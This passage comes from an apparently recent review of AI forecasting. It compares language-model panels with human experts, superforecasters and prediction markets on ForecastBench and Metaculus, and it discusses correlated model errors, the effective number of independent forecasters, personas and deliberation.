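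Organisers could use cheap model panels in this way to find ambiguous questions before specialists see them. But in this case the human panel's different answers showed that something was wrong. If the models had replaced the specialists, the lower figure might have gone into the risk model unnoticed.

The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both model panels' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Observations made after the human study showed ice loss almost exactly on its 2000–2010 trend. When Lorenz and Fritz gave these observations to the GPT-5.1 panel, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that the panel responds to evidence, but not that it responds by the right amount, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that it does.

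Agreement with experts would be better evidence if the models had reached their answers independently. But they learned from much the same literature as the experts and received the same starting figures, so both could repeat the same mistake. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found some sign of shared errors on Metaculus. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' probabilities were too high or too low on much the same topics where language models later erred, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure rests on only five topics, so it is weak evidence at most.

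### Questions that resolve

Forecasting benchmarks are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers when the AI systems make their forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

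"Indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", and the comparison is indirect. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters, who normally work in teams, had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This criticism is fair, and the benchmark probably understates what a good team can do. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions and that some models copy market prices. Entrants see a price for each market question, and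 GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much information the entrants' forecasts add to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the entrants, because it uses prices from the day the forecasts were due, while the entrants saw prices from ten days earlier. But even against the older prices, 75% of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the market.

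Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores about 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument holds for the superforecasters, but Cassi's system had attracted attention because it scored so well, probably on many of the same questions.

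Other work suggests that most models add little to a market forecast that is close to certain. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company's preprint, bases the claim in its title on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It also finds that superforecasters added much more in the one round with human forecasts. In *TimeSeek* (2026), seven of ten models beat the market when its price was near 50%, but models did worst against the market when its price was near 0 or 100%.

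Access to a market price matters for forecasts of AI risk because many of the important questions have no active market. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on market questions without prices and 68.1 with them, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. These models lacked the search tools of the best entrants, so their scores understate what AI can do without prices, but the difference shows how much of a good score can come from the price.

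Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. AI systems ("bots") and its best human forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. For each question, Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pro team gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The bot team's score is the average over all questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots scored −20.0 as a team, which is equivalent to giving about 57% to an outcome the Pros put at 70%.

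In spring 2026 the score was −1.25 (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*), so the bots nearly matched Pros who could see and discuss each other's forecasts that season. By summer the score was −0.26, well within the range expected from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though Pros still took the top four places in the individual ranking. In a separate Metaculus competition open to everyone, bots held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes a bot.

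*The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* correctly objects that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who follow a particular team process. But the Metaculus results make it hard to argue that the parity on ForecastBench comes only from an outdated human baseline.

These questions resolve within months and are mostly about whether something will happen. Risk models need conditional estimates, such as how often an attacker would succeed using a certain AI. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Researchers there expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. AI forecasters have also made the same errors as humans about AI. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters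 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that AI solved one shortly afterwards.

### How many forecasters is a panel worth?

Averaging works best when people make different errors. Suppose that *N* forecasts have equally large errors and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

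independent forecasts. If ρ is 0.3, five forecasts are worth 2.3 independent ones. If ρ is 0.9, five are worth 1.09, and a thousand are worth only 1.11.

The higher figure is realistic for copies of one small model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Averaging 30 copies reduced the error by 1.7% in the typical case, because the copies' answers varied at random around the wrong value. If their errors had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

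Three rounds of debate also left the shared error unchanged, though they reduced the spread of the answers by 93%. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much as those that debated. Earlier experiments with people had similar results. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only small and medium-sized models with extended reasoning switched off, so the largest and most capable models might behave differently.

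Larger models also make similar errors on forecasting questions, but the published correlations exaggerate how much bias they share. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But surprising outcomes make all forecasters' errors correlated, including those of people. If two forecasters say 60% and the event doesn't happen, both are off by 60 points, even if they reasoned differently.

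Comparing pairs of models on the same events reduces this problem. For events after the models' training data ended, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.75 between the squared errors of different Claude models, but 0.53 between those of Claude and Qwen models, which come from different companies. Bad luck with the outcomes can't easily explain that gap, so choosing models from different companies should add some variety.

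Personas add much less. In the first round of the ransomware rerun, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. One model's final answers can therefore look nearly unanimous even though another model would have given a noticeably different figure, so Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models. In the malware study, they replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas, which changed the panel's estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

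Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether deliberation improves forecasts on 202 questions that had since resolved. Groups of three models made forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and answered again. When GPT-5, Claude and Gemini deliberated with the same information, their error fell by about 4%. Three copies of one model got slightly worse, though this could be chance. Since the copies also answered twice, a second attempt alone probably doesn't explain the mixed groups' gain. The evidence is weak, because the 4% gain would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four kinds of group. The mixed groups were already about 5% more accurate than the copies before deliberation, so averaging different models' forecasts may achieve as much as having the models deliberate.

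A panel's models need to be accurate as well as varied. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that the best combinations use accurate models that differ from one another. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best bots.

Human specialists can also contribute facts that are unavailable to the models. A ransomware negotiator, for example, may know what victims paid in cases that never became public. Schneider and Schramm tried to test the value of such private information by giving each model different facts about a question. But even giving a model all the facts didn't significantly improve its forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether models pool information well. Organisers could add a negotiator's knowledge to the evidence package, but they would have to interview the negotiator first.
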